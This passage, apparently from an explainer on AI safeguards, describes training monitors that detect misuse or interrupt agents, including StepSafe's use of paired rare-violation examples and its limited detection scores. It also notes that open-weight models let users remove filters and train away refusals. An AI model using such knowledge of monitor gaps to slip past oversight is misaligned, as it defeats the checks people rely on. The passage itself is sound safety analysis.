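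Safeguards outside the model also need training examples of rare cases. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a hacking detector trained on synthetic cases from an automated red-teaming system. In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor that decides when to interrupt an agent. They wrote extra examples of rare violations and paired each with a nearly identical harmless case. They also gave safe and dangerous steps equal total weight in training, because the many routine steps would otherwise have dominated.

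Training the monitor involves the same choice between frequency and worst-case weighting, but the choice is easier because the monitor has only one job, so worst-case training can't make it worse at anything else. The monitor can still be far from reliable. StepSafe's detection rate minus its false-alarm rate was 53 percentage points, compared with 46.2 for the best earlier open-source monitor. A monitor that caught 70% of the dangerous cases and wrongly flagged 17% of the safe ones would also score 53.

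For a model that runs only on the developer's servers, it seems sensible to train broadly against common harms, use some paired examples for severe ones, and put most of the protection against severe misuse outside the model. This approach fails for open-weight models, because users can leave out the filter and the account checks and train away the refusals. So the developer has to decide before release whether the model's abilities are safe to give to the most dangerous person who might want them.
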